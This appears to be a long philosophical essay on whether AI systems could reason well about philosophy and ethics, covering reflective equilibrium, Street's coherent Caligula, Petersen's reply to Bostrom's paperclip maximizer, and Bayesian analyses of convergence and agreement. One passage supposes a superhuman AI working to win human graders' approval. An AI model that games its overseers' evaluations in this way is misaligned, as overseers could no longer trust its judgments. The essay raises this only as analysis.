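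A commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian agent could feel confused too. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails, the agent becomes less certain about the coin and has a reason to investigate. This kind of confusion helps if the agent's prior already includes the right explanation, but it wouldn't help Dai's agent with the box.

Dai suspects that philosophy can solve any kind of problem, but very slowly, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People once used philosophy to answer individual questions about nature, and later to work out how to do science.

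Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a "hidden state". Someone thinking about insects might propose that an animal matters if it can feel pain, then evaluate the idea by asking whether a worm that flinches is in pain. What she has read and argued about also changes which ideas occur to her and which arguments convince her. Dai calls this state hidden because other people can read the person's arguments but cannot observe the change that produced them.

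Developers might train an AI to imitate good evaluations and then let it search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai fears that leaving out the other two parts could be disastrous in the long run. An AI that had learned to evaluate arguments exactly as a philosopher of 1950 did could find the arguments that philosopher would have liked best, but it would never outgrow those standards. Imitation may not supply the missing parts, because there are few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas and no records of the hidden state.

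Mathematicians have hidden states too, but AIs have become very good at mathematics without observing them. The AIs could develop their own habits because they got feedback from a checker on which proofs worked. This suggests that the lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle in philosophy than the hidden state.

Dai also compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an imaginary computer devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It can revise its answer any number of times, and it solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer. Such a machine can solve Turing's problem of whether a program will stop. It writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but while the answer is "no", nobody watching can tell whether it will change. Philosophers may likewise have found the right answer to an old question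 without knowing it, whereas in mathematics a proof can end the debate. The comparison assumes that philosophers would eventually settle on an answer, but they might keep revising forever.

If Dai's account is right, philosophy is part of general intelligence, since general intelligence includes solving unfamiliar problems. An AI that could invent new sciences would need the slow method, or something just as general. But an AI can learn the fast methods from textbooks without having the ability people used to find them. It could then do centuries' worth of science by existing methods while remaining a poor philosopher. So on Dai's account, a superintelligence is unlikely to lack philosophical ability forever, but there could be a dangerous period when AIs are powerful and don't yet have it.

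### Williamson's case that philosophy is a science

In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series, Williamson attributes part of the disagreement to two senses of the word "science". It can mean natural science, with its experiments and measuring instruments, or more broadly any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematicians seldom do experiments, and historians work mainly from documents, but both do science in the broad sense, and Williamson says philosophers do too. He recalls an opponent who was willing to deny that historians know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg but did not know what to say about mathematics, since physics depends on it.

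Philosophers mostly can't prove their claims as mathematicians do, but every proof starts from principles that mathematicians accept without proof, as Williamson (2019) points out in *Armchair Philosophy*. Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from self-evident laws of logic and found that some of the laws he needed were not self-evident. He concluded in 1907 that we tend to believe such principles because we can see that their consequences are true. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A physicist may defend a fundamental theory in the same way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many different facts, and the philosopher David Lewis defended his metaphysical theories like this too.

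Williamson also thinks thought experiments are less peculiar than they look. A philosopher who asks whether the person in an imaginary case would see a tree is judging what would be true if the case were real. People make such judgments whenever they choose between options, and they need to be fairly reliable at them. Williamson calls the philosophical use of this skill "an unintended by-product". A capable AI would need the skill as well, because it cannot plan without judging what would happen if it acted differently.

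This supports the by-product answer for judgments that experience can correct, such as whether a bridge would hold, but not for judgments about whether pushing someone off the bridge would be wrong. Williamson grants that everyone might judge a case the same way because of an inborn bias.

Williamson's other main argument is that philosophers underrate their subject's progress because they imagine that scientists are always discovering new laws, when much of science consists of building better models. For example, a biologist who wants to know why species don't have three sexes can model how three-sex reproduction might work and see what goes wrong. Philosophers build models too, and computer scientists have used philosophers' models of knowledge to study how information passes between machines. Williamson adds that some work belongs to both philosophy and linguistics, so it would be odd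 if linguists were making progress on it and philosophers were not.

His evidence is best for the parts of philosophy closest to logic and language. Elsewhere, a model may assume what is in dispute. He mentions the use of game theory to explain why everyone can end up worse off when everyone acts rationally. In the standard example, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both get longer sentences than if neither had. The usual analysis assumes that each prisoner should treat the other's choice as fixed. If the prisoners were near-perfect copies, an evidential decision theorist would reject that assumption, for the same reason that one-boxers reject it in Newcomb's problem, and building the model doesn't settle who is right.

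Russell's point also gives a reason to doubt that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to philosophy. AIs have mostly proved theorems from axioms that people had already chosen. If philosophy resembles choosing the axioms, those proofs are weak evidence of how good an AI would be at it.

### If Williamson is right

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* considers what Williamson's view would mean for AI. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, an AI that can carry out those methods should be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions instead of a few brilliant ones, thousands of copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. But the post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

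A critic of an earlier version of the post replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in its list of Williamson's claims. Most of the claims sounded about as plausible as before, though the comparison is a little unfair to Williamson because the list left out his arguments. The critic's main objection was that classifying philosophy as a science doesn't show that the training that works for science will work for philosophy. People expect AI to master science and mathematics because mistakes in those fields have consequences. An AI that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at almost everything, but one that decided it had a duty to spread a bizarre creed could still work perfectly well.

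This seems right, so the argument from shared methods is incomplete. Williamson's best reply would be that theoretical physicists also go beyond what they can test, relying on habits that have worked elsewhere. His case would then depend on how well such habits carry over to philosophy.

Another participant thought philosophy differs in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, and gave a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem as an example. But most decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey hold the view that this participant treated as an obvious error.

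### Philosophy as the clarification of language

Dai and Williamson both assume that philosophers are trying to find general answers. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought they should instead clear up confusions caused by language. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he considers the sentence "It is five o'clock on the sun", which seems to make sense because we know what "five o'clock" means on Earth. But we originally set our clocks by the sun's position in the sky. Once we notice that nobody has explained what it would mean to do that on the sun itself, we stop trying to work out what time it is there.

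If this is what philosophy is for, language models may already be close to the best humans at it. They are good at finding ambiguities and rewriting muddled sentences, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make them better at both. They have also learned from an enormous amount of ordinary speech. Williamson quotes J. L. Austin, who argued that everyday words contain all the distinctions that many generations have found worth drawing. Austin thought these distinctions were likely to be sounder than any a philosopher would invent in an armchair, at least in ordinary practical matters.

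That qualification matters because the hardest questions are often about cases that ordinary speakers never had to discuss, such as whether a person who is copied has survived. Clarifying the words can show that "survive" has several meanings, but someone about to be copied still has to decide whether to be afraid. Similarly, an AI could explain that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem use "rational" differently, but someone facing the problem would still have to choose how many boxes to take.

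In *The Philosopher*, Williamson rejects the Wittgensteinian picture, comparing it to saying that philosophers only clean the aircraft before someone else flies it. He thinks metaphysicians are more interested in what time is really like than in what people mean by "time". If he is right, an AI that excelled at clarifying language would have mastered a useful part of philosophy but still have most of it left to learn.

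### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that each generation of AIs grade the next, which works only if, at every step, good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might stop being true at some level, but thinks that unlikely because it holds in other subjects and seems to hold in philosophy so far.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. It can take hours to solve a sudoku and only a minute to check the solution. But in chess, judging whether a move is the best one can't be much easier than finding the best move. A position typically has about 35 legal moves, so if you had a quick way to judge a move, you could soon find the best by trying it on each of them. To do either with certainty, you would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on.

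Philosophy may be like this if a good argument is one that survives every objection. If every argument, objection and reply invites ten responses, three rounds of debate produce 1,000 lines to examine. One answer is that a conclusion is of little use if its only support is that somebody checked every line. Useful knowledge usually comes with a reason that people can follow and apply elsewhere. But some philosophical questions may still have no short, convincing answer.

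The chess comparison fits philosophical conclusions better than it fits arguments. There are too many possible essays to try each one, so people might recognise a brilliant argument that they could never have found. But Newcomb's problem offers only two choices. Anyone who could reliably recognise the right one could find it by considering both, so recognising the answer is as hard as finding it.

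Chess programs nevertheless became far better than human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. It didn't need a judge who could recognise the best moves, because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Bentham's Bulldog's ladder has no such result to correct the graders. If each generation had a 5 percent chance of adopting a persuasive mistake that all its successors inherited, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Later generations would be better at spotting bad reasoning, so they might correct some earlier mistakes. They would have more trouble with a mistake about what counts as good reasoning, because they would have learned to judge by it.

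Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they agree. People with enough competence in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and an AI with enough competence in philosophy might likewise see that certain moral theories are true. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* similarly proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with each other and with careful human thinkers. Dai answered that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet discovered, so nobody would know to test them on it.

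In a reply to Carlsmith, who also hopes to use the gap between producing and evaluating philosophy, Dai doubts that humans could safely grade a superhuman AI that was trying hard to get their approval. Dai also points out that philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Whoever builds the ladder has to choose the initial graders from among these philosophers before any AI is good enough to identify which of them are right.

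## Does careful reasoning lead to truth, or only to consistency?

Philosophers can go on disagreeing after they have corrected every mistake in their logic. An AI that never made such mistakes might be no better placed. Its beliefs would be consistent, but whether they were true would depend on what it had believed to begin with. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Reasoning takes a thinker from some beliefs to others.
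2. When several beliefs conflict, logic shows that at least one is false, but not which one.
3. To decide which to give up, the thinker has to rely on other beliefs, or on a sense of what is plausible, and these may be wrong too.
4. Two thinkers with different starting points could therefore both reason perfectly and reach consistent sets of beliefs that contradict each other.
5. At least one of them would then have false beliefs, so perfect reasoning does not guarantee the truth.

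The argument is less worrying in science, because observation gives people beliefs they did not choose. Two engineers who disagree about how much weight a bridge can hold can load it until it collapses, and at least one of them will have to reconsider, whereas moral philosophers have no comparable way to test their views.

### Hume, Achilles and the Tortoise

David Hume made a similar argument about what people want. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he allowed that reason can correct a desire by showing that it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink a glass of poison they think is wine, or that the person has chosen means that won't work. But Hume thought that someone who understood all the facts and still preferred the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on the finger would not be reasoning badly. If he was right, a superintelligence could know everything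 about suffering without caring about it.

Lewis Carroll showed that even logic needs something besides beliefs. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He then asks why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles answers that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end.

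The Tortoise agrees to everything Achilles tells him about what follows from what but never draws the conclusion. Similarly, a computer file that contains "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" won't get a match cancelled unless a program acts on it. A reasoner needs habits of inference as well as beliefs, and it cannot acquire the first of these habits through argument.

Carroll's story also gives some support to people who trust their moral starting points. Everyone draws logical conclusions without first proving that they are entitled to, so the lack of proof can't be enough to discredit a starting point. But while an AI has to draw conclusions to do mathematics, it doesn't have to care whether anyone suffers.

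### Reflective equilibrium

In practice, most moral philosophers revise both their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Nelson Goodman described this method for rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People change a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. The political philosopher John Rawls used the same method in ethics. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Cath, 2016) explains that Rawls named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he had recommended much the same method earlier.

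In reflective equilibrium, a thinker begins with considered judgments, meaning those made in good conditions for moral thought, such as when calm and well informed. The thinker then looks for principles that explain those judgments, and revises both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a "wide" version, in which the thinker also considers rival sets of principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

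An example based on one of Peter Singer's shows how this works. Suppose someone holds three considered judgments:

- You must save a child from drowning in a pond, even if wading in ruins your $5,000 watch.
- You may spend $5,000 on a holiday, even if a charity would have used the money to save a child abroad.
- If saving a child would cost you the same and be just as certain to work, your duty to do it does not depend on where the child is.

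You can consistently hold any two of these claims, but not all three. If you must save the child in the pond and location makes no difference, you must also give the $5,000 to the charity.

Anna gives up the judgment about the holiday. Her new principle is that you must save a life whenever you can do it for $5,000 or less. She tests it and sees that after each gift she faces the same choice again, until she is nearly as poor as the people she is helping. She accepts this, as Singer was inclined to, and attributes her reluctance to selfishness.

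Ben gives up the judgment about location. His first principle is that you owe help only to people nearby. He then imagines watching on a screen as a child drowns in a pool on another continent. He could drain the pool by remote control, but it would cost him a $5,000 machine. He is sure he would have to drain it, so distance can't be what matters. He decides instead that the duty is strict when an emergency falls to one person, and that poverty is a lasting problem everyone shares, so each person owes only a fair share of the cost.

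Both have now reached equilibrium. Their principles fit their judgments, and each can explain away the other's intuition, since Anna thinks Ben is making excuses and Ben thinks Anna is taking a simple principle too far. A third consistent option is to keep the other two judgments and deny that we must save the child in the pond. Almost nobody would choose it, but only because they are so sure that it is wrong. Someone with ten unrelated conflicts like this one could restore consistency in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways by giving up one judgment in each.

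Wide reflective equilibrium should reduce that number, because an argument that settles one conflict may settle others too. But Anna and Ben would have to judge how good each argument was, and might disagree about that as well. Defenders answer that there is no better method. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so people have little choice but to appeal to human judgment in some way.

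### The coherent Caligula

Anna and Ben are both decent people, but Allan Gibbard and later Sharon Street asked whether someone could be just as consistent but monstrous. Street's example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people for fun. His values and factual beliefs fit together perfectly.

It is hard to find an argument that would persuade him. He agrees that his victims are in agony, and their agony is what he enjoys. He also agrees that he would hate to be in their place. If someone tells him that his victims' pain matters as much as his own, he can reply that it doesn't matter to him without contradicting anything else he believes.

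Christine Korsgaard, who defends a view derived from Immanuel Kant, thinks Caligula must be contradicting himself somewhere. In outline, she argues that anyone who acts for reasons treats their own goals as worth pursuing because they chose them. They must therefore value the capacity to choose, which other people also have. Gibbard's Caligula was a reply to her. Caligula can say that he values his own capacity to choose and nobody else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are by nature shared, so what counts as a reason for one person must count for others. If that were true, careful reasoning would lead everyone to at least a basic morality, but Caligula can consistently deny this claim too.

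*Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) observes that many people would call an agent like this objectively wicked, whatever the agent thinks or feels, and that moral realists can easily explain why. Street is an anti-realist, so she has to soften the example. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog commentary on her article of that name, reports four replies. First, hardly any real person could be so coherent. Second, if we imagined Caligula in full detail, his reasons might seem less strange. Third, his having a reason to torture gives us no reason to join in, and we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be entitled to stop him.

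The first reply is less reassuring about AI than about people, because a superintelligence might be able to organize its values into a perfect system, while human values are too muddled for that. The last two replies explain how we could oppose Caligula without showing that he has made a mistake.

Street thinks the example is a problem for realists. If there are countless coherent systems of value and only one is true, a realist who trusts her own is like someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery just because she has a ticket. A realist can answer that the comparison assumes equal odds. Lottery tickets have equal chances because a random draw picks the winner, but no random draw decided whether pain is bad, so nobody has to treat "pain is good" as equally likely. This is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but Caligula could use the same defence to treat "pain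 is good" as the more likely view.

Derek Parfit objected that Street was asking for the impossible, like demanding proof that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. Failing to give that proof wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. Parfit was right about that, but we can check a clock against other clocks and the sun. We have nothing similar to check two coherent moral systems against when they disagree.

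### Is reflective equilibrium enough?

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise the problem without relying on evolution or doubting moral truth. They assume that a subject contains truths that people did not make up, and ask how well the method would help someone find them. They imagine a person whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. The person is calm and confident and follows the method without mistakes, but still holds this belief at the end. Most of us would say the belief is still unreasonable. So someone can follow the method perfectly and end up with views that are not even reasonable, let alone true.

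An obvious repair to reflective equilibrium is to let people start only from judgments they have good reason to accept. Kelly and McGrath reply that what matters most would then be whatever makes some judgments reasonable and others not, which is settled before the method begins. A judgment can meet Rawls's definition of "considered" without being reasonable, since a calm, well-informed person can still believe something awful.

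T. M. Scanlon has defended reflective equilibrium by arguing that the apparent alternatives to it are illusory. He would say that its critics also end up weighing principles against judgments, including the judgment that random killing is wrong. This shows that people can't avoid the method, but it may still fail those who start from unreasonable judgments. Kelly and McGrath's point implies that training an AI to make its beliefs coherent would not be enough. Somebody would also have to make sure that it started from reasonable judgments or could recognise them.

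### Could coherence make a superintelligence ethical?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence could not easily be both coherent and monstrous. He is replying to Nick Bostrom's warning about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible.

Petersen first points out that even this goal is vague. The AI's designers would have to say whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody has any paper left to hold together. They couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was. This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI changes its final goal because the old one fell short of some standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it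 had no standard, the change was arbitrary and the AI learned nothing.

People seem to learn better goals, as Ebenezer Scrooge did when he came to value good company over money. Happiness is too vague a goal to have guided his actions, even if we say that he always wanted it and only found a better way to get it. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between working out what a vague goal involves and finding the means to achieve it. The standard for this reasoning is coherence among all of a thinker's goals and beliefs, which he thinks is too formal to be a goal itself.

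Petersen then argues that coherence requires a thinker to take its future selves into account. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Street gave the same attitude to a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and try to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks her plans are plainly incoherent. Street also described someone who holds the attitude coherently, because they feel pain on Tuesdays but do not mind it. Petersen replies that such a person is simply avoiding distress, whatever day it is.

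The boundaries of a self are harder to draw for software. An AI could copy itself, merge memories with other programs and redesign its successors, so it would want to preserve its goal rather than a particular self. Petersen expects it to reason the same way about its designers, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. It should therefore find out what they wanted. They wanted useful paperclips, and paperclips would be useful only if people with paper survive. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's, and the AI would find no natural place to stop. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen says "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

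The part about vague goals is convincing. An AI that is unsure whether useless paperclips count has a good reason to ask what paperclips are for. But the AI could find out what its designers wanted without coming to want it too. Learning that her parents had her in the hope that she would run the family firm does not make a woman want to run it. The lack of a sharp line between selves also does not show that the difference between them is unimportant, since noon and midnight are very different even though there is no sharp line between day and night. And Caligula could take everyone's goals into account in order to frustrate them.

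Petersen admits that his argument does not cover an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. Even if he is right, the argument shows only that an AI would respect other people's goals. That would make it right about ethics only if ethics consists of respecting people's goals, which is not true under every moral theory.

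### Are intuitions evidence?

Michael Huemer disputes the claim that when people's beliefs conflict, they can rely only on their other beliefs or on an unreliable sense of plausibility. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he argues that an intuition is a kind of appearance. For example, it seems true that torturing people for fun is wrong, even before you have reasoned your way to that conclusion. Huemer holds that it is reasonable to believe things are as they seem unless there are grounds for doubt. We already treat vision this way when we believe there is a table in front of us without first proving that our eyes work.

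On this view, an intuition is how things seem to someone, which can differ from what she believes. Anna may come to believe that holidays are wrong while they still seem fine to her, much as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Intuitions can therefore count against a consistent set of beliefs, somewhat as observations do.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer argued that philosophers should give less weight to intuitions that culture, evolution, emotion or self-interest would probably produce whether or not they were true. He put more trust in certain formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It is hard to think of a bias that would make people believe that. Sorting intuitions this way could help with the case of the pond. Self-interest favors the judgment that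 we may spend the money on a holiday, and evolution would lead us to care more about a child we can see. That is some reason to prefer Anna's answer to Ben's.

Huemer's reply shows that starting points need not be arbitrary, and that people can find fault with some of them without knowing the right answer. It is less effective against Caligula. Huemer's formal principle requires only that if Caligula ranks a world with 1,000 victims above one with 100, and that one above a world with ten, he also ranks the first above the last. The intuitions that count against him are about suffering, and a sceptic can more easily explain these by evolution or culture than formal ones. Intuitions that are harder to attribute to bias tend to imply less about how anyone should live. Caligula also has his own intuitions, and Huemer's rule allows him to trust them until he has grounds for doubt.

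### Knowledge that goes beyond consistency

Bentham's Bulldog replies more directly that people already know many things they could consistently deny. They know, for example, that a leprechaun did not appear in the bedroom two minutes ago, make a cup of soup and vanish, and that the universe is not five minutes old. Good reasoning must therefore consist of more than avoiding contradictions. Humans have whatever else it requires, and AI developers could presumably copy it. On this view, a thinker's sense of what is plausible has some connection with the truth.

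It does refute the view that reasoning well is only a matter of consistency. How much it helps with philosophy depends on what is needed besides consistency, which may differ from case to case. A preference for simple explanations is enough to dismiss the leprechaun, and any AI that is good at prediction will have something like that preference.

Bentham's Bulldog also mentions two theories that philosophers now plausibly know to be false. One is logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or testable by experience. Critics noticed that the theory itself seems to fail this test. Their objection relied largely on checking for consistency, which a superintelligence would do very well.

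The other theory is average utilitarianism, on which the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. Suppose ten people are tortured and each has a welfare of −100. If we add 90 people who are tortured slightly less and have a welfare of −90, the average rises to −91, so this is an improvement according to the theory. Most people find that absurd, but an average utilitarian could accept it without contradiction. To reject the theory for this reason, a thinker has to judge that adding 90 tortured people cannot make things better. That judgement is a moral starting point, and a sceptic will say we are confident of it but do not know it.

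One explanation of such knowledge is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, which would make it unsurprising that humans have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this explanation can't cover everything, because whether time really passes or whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The claim that morality depends on attitudes is itself untestable, so anyone who claims to know it must think that untestable matters can be known.

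The argument is therefore a good reason to think humans have something worth copying, but it doesn't show what that is. Developers who can't identify it would have to copy human judgment as a whole, including any mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Bentham's Bulldog gives only about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

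### What greater intelligence would add

Greater intelligence would help a thinker find conflicts. The conflict among the three judgments about the pond shows only when someone considers them together, and a person with 1,000 beliefs has about 166 million sets of three to check. People notice a tiny fraction of the conflicts among their beliefs, usually because someone else points one out. A superintelligence could check far more sets, including sets of dozens of beliefs.

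It would also be better at imagining alternatives. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. A superintelligence would probably find such cases in minutes, and might find a better principle than either Anna's or Ben's. But new ideas can also rescue a theory that seemed to be failing, so the number of consistent views could grow instead of shrinking.

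An AI would have an unusual advantage in removing known biases. A person who has thought about one case can't forget it before considering the next, but developers can give the same cases to fresh copies of an AI in different orders and compare the answers. If the order changes the verdict, the AI has a bias, though the test doesn't show which verdict is correct. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a bias. Some would say that loving your own children more than a stranger's distorts moral judgment, while others think anyone who didn't would be missing something important.

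People still disagree about whether greater intelligence would also bring better starting points. Training might well improve an AI's sense of probability and scale, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes. But training on forecasting or engineering would not correct the values of a Caligula, who needs accurate beliefs about pain to cause it.

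## What does probability theory say about coherence and truth?

People tend to trust a story more when its parts fit together, and to feel surer of a conclusion when someone else has also reached it. The coherent Caligula is a reason for caution here, since his values fit together perfectly. Probability theory specifies more exactly when coherence is a sign of truth.

The basic tool is Bayes' rule, under which the updated odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Odds of 9 to 1 are the same as a probability of 0.9.

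### When starting points stop mattering

Suppose Carla gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and Dev gives it 0.1. Both have coherent beliefs. They then see ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together these multiply each person's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so Carla's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1 and Dev's rise from 1:9 to about 114:1.

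| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After ten pieces, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| After ten pieces, each equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Even someone who started at one in a million would reach about even odds after 20 pieces of the first kind of evidence. Carla and Dev could keep receiving the second kind forever without getting any closer.

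David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Carla and Dev must see the same endless stream of evidence, and it must eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Dev must also give zero probability to any event that Carla gives zero probability. Dev will then give probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. For Carla to do the same, she must give zero probability to any event that Dev gives zero probability.

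Merging can be slow. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, one person expects a coin to land heads about 11 percent of the time and another expects 89 percent. The coin in fact lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 flips, both expect heads on the next flip with a probability of about 64 or 65 percent. But there are still claims about the coin's long-run behaviour on which they differ by 23 percentage points, down from 99 at the start. (Because this coin's bias is fixed, it is a related theorem that guarantees they will eventually agree.)

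Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires the condition about zero probabilities. When there are enough possibilities, everyone has to give some of them zero probability, and no general principle determines which. For example, Wei Dai's agent gives zero probability to the existence of a box that can determine whether any given program will stop, so the agent may never agree with people who take such a box seriously.

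Rational people can even move further apart after seeing the same limited evidence. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts. One gives a party a 42 percent chance of winning an election, and the other gives it 58 percent. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate and drops to 33 percent, while the second thinks it has nominated its stronger one and rises to 67 percent. Neither has made a mistake, because how the news should change each expert's estimate depends on what that expert already believed.

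The most serious obstacle for philosophy is the condition that the evidence must eventually settle every question. A presentist and an eternalist expect the same observations, so they can agree about everything they will ever see and still disagree about whether the past exists.

### What could count as evidence for a philosophical claim?

By Bayes' rule, something is evidence for a philosophical claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Intuitions are the obvious candidate. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five others. Huemer would treat this intuition as some evidence that pushing him is wrong. A debunker would say that evolution would have given people the intuition whether or not pushing him is wrong, so it is not evidence.

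Suppose Carla and Dev both start with a credence of 0.5 that pushing the man is wrong. Carla thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people would have the intuition that it is wrong if it were wrong, and a 30 percent chance if it were not. Dev thinks the chance is 90 percent in both cases. When a survey finds that people do have the intuition, Carla's credence rises to 0.75 and Dev's stays at 0.5. A larger survey will not resolve their disagreement, because both already accept the result. They disagree about how moral truth relates to what people think, which is itself a philosophical question.

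New arguments are another candidate, since arguments change philosophers' minds more often than observations do. But standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs and so could never learn from a valid argument. A superintelligence would come closer to this ideal than people do, so it would learn less from new arguments and depend more on whether its premises were right.

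### Agreement between witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who tell the same story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he thought witnesses whom nobody would believe individually could be convincing together, because independent liars would be unlikely to invent the same story.

Suppose there are 100 suspects, each equally likely to be the culprit. Each witness has a 0.3 chance of naming the culprit, and otherwise picks at random from the other 99. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.01 to 0.30. If a second, independent witness also names him, it rises to about 0.95, because the chance that both name the culprit is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, while the chance that both name the same innocent person is only 0.7 × 0.7/99, or about 0.005.

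| Witnesses who name John | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|
| One | 0.30 |
| Two, independent | 0.95 |
| Three, independent | 0.999 |
| Two, with a 10 percent chance that the second copied the first | 0.60 |
| Two, when the second certainly copied the first | 0.30 |
| Any number who name people no better than chance | 0.01 |

Even a small chance that one witness copied the other greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Two independent witnesses would very rarely pick the same innocent person, so if John is innocent, copying is by far the most likely reason they agree.

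Philosophers long disputed the last row. Lewis thought that agreement could not make a claim credible unless each witness already had some credibility. Laurence BonJour, who then held that coherence is what justifies beliefs, replied in 1985 that witnesses needed only to be independent. Huemer in 1997, and later Erik Olsson in a more general proof, showed that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. If each report alone leaves the probability of guilt unchanged, and the only thing linking the reports is the fact they are about, then any number of reports together also leave it unchanged.

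Huemer later withdrew the objection. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he still accepts that the assumptions contradict each other, but asks which of them a defender of coherence has to make. He has proposed other definitions of independence and of lacking credibility that avoid the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on these definitions coherence can justify beliefs that have no credibility of their own, but nobody has shown that it must.

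A person's considered judgments are like the testimony of witnesses. If each is somewhat more likely to be true than chance and they come from different sources, a principle that fits them all is well supported. If they all come from one upbringing, ten judgments may be little better evidence than one. Caligula's values may cohere as well as anyone's, but this gives him no reason to think they are true unless his individual judgments have some connection with the truth.

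### Agreement between AIs

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting the philosophical conclusions that several independently developed AIs agree on. The witness example shows that their agreement is weaker evidence if the AIs are not really independent. Two AIs that learned from the same books resemble a witness and a copier, even if their developers never spoke to each other. They may both believe something just because most of the books assume it. Running a thousand copies of one AI adds even less evidence, although it shows which of its answers vary by chance.

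Many philosophical questions also have only a few possible answers, which makes agreement weaker evidence of truth. Two people guessing at random will pick the same suspect out of 100 only 1 percent of the time, but they will agree about Newcomb's problem half the time. Suppose ten AIs with independent errors all recommend taking one box, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If each AI had a 60 percent chance of being right, the probability that one-boxing is correct is about 98 percent. If each had a 40 percent chance, it is about 2 percent. Someone who thought these two levels of accuracy equally likely should stay at 50 percent, because the agreement would not favor either answer.

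Two AIs separately arriving at the same detailed theory of consciousness would be more impressive if nobody had ever written anything like it. There are so many possible theories that something must have led both AIs to this one. It might be the truth, or it might be a tendency that every successful learner has, such as a preference for simple theories. If all AIs prefer simplicity, they could converge on a simple moral theory whether or not morality is simple. Training them on different data would not remove this dependence between them.

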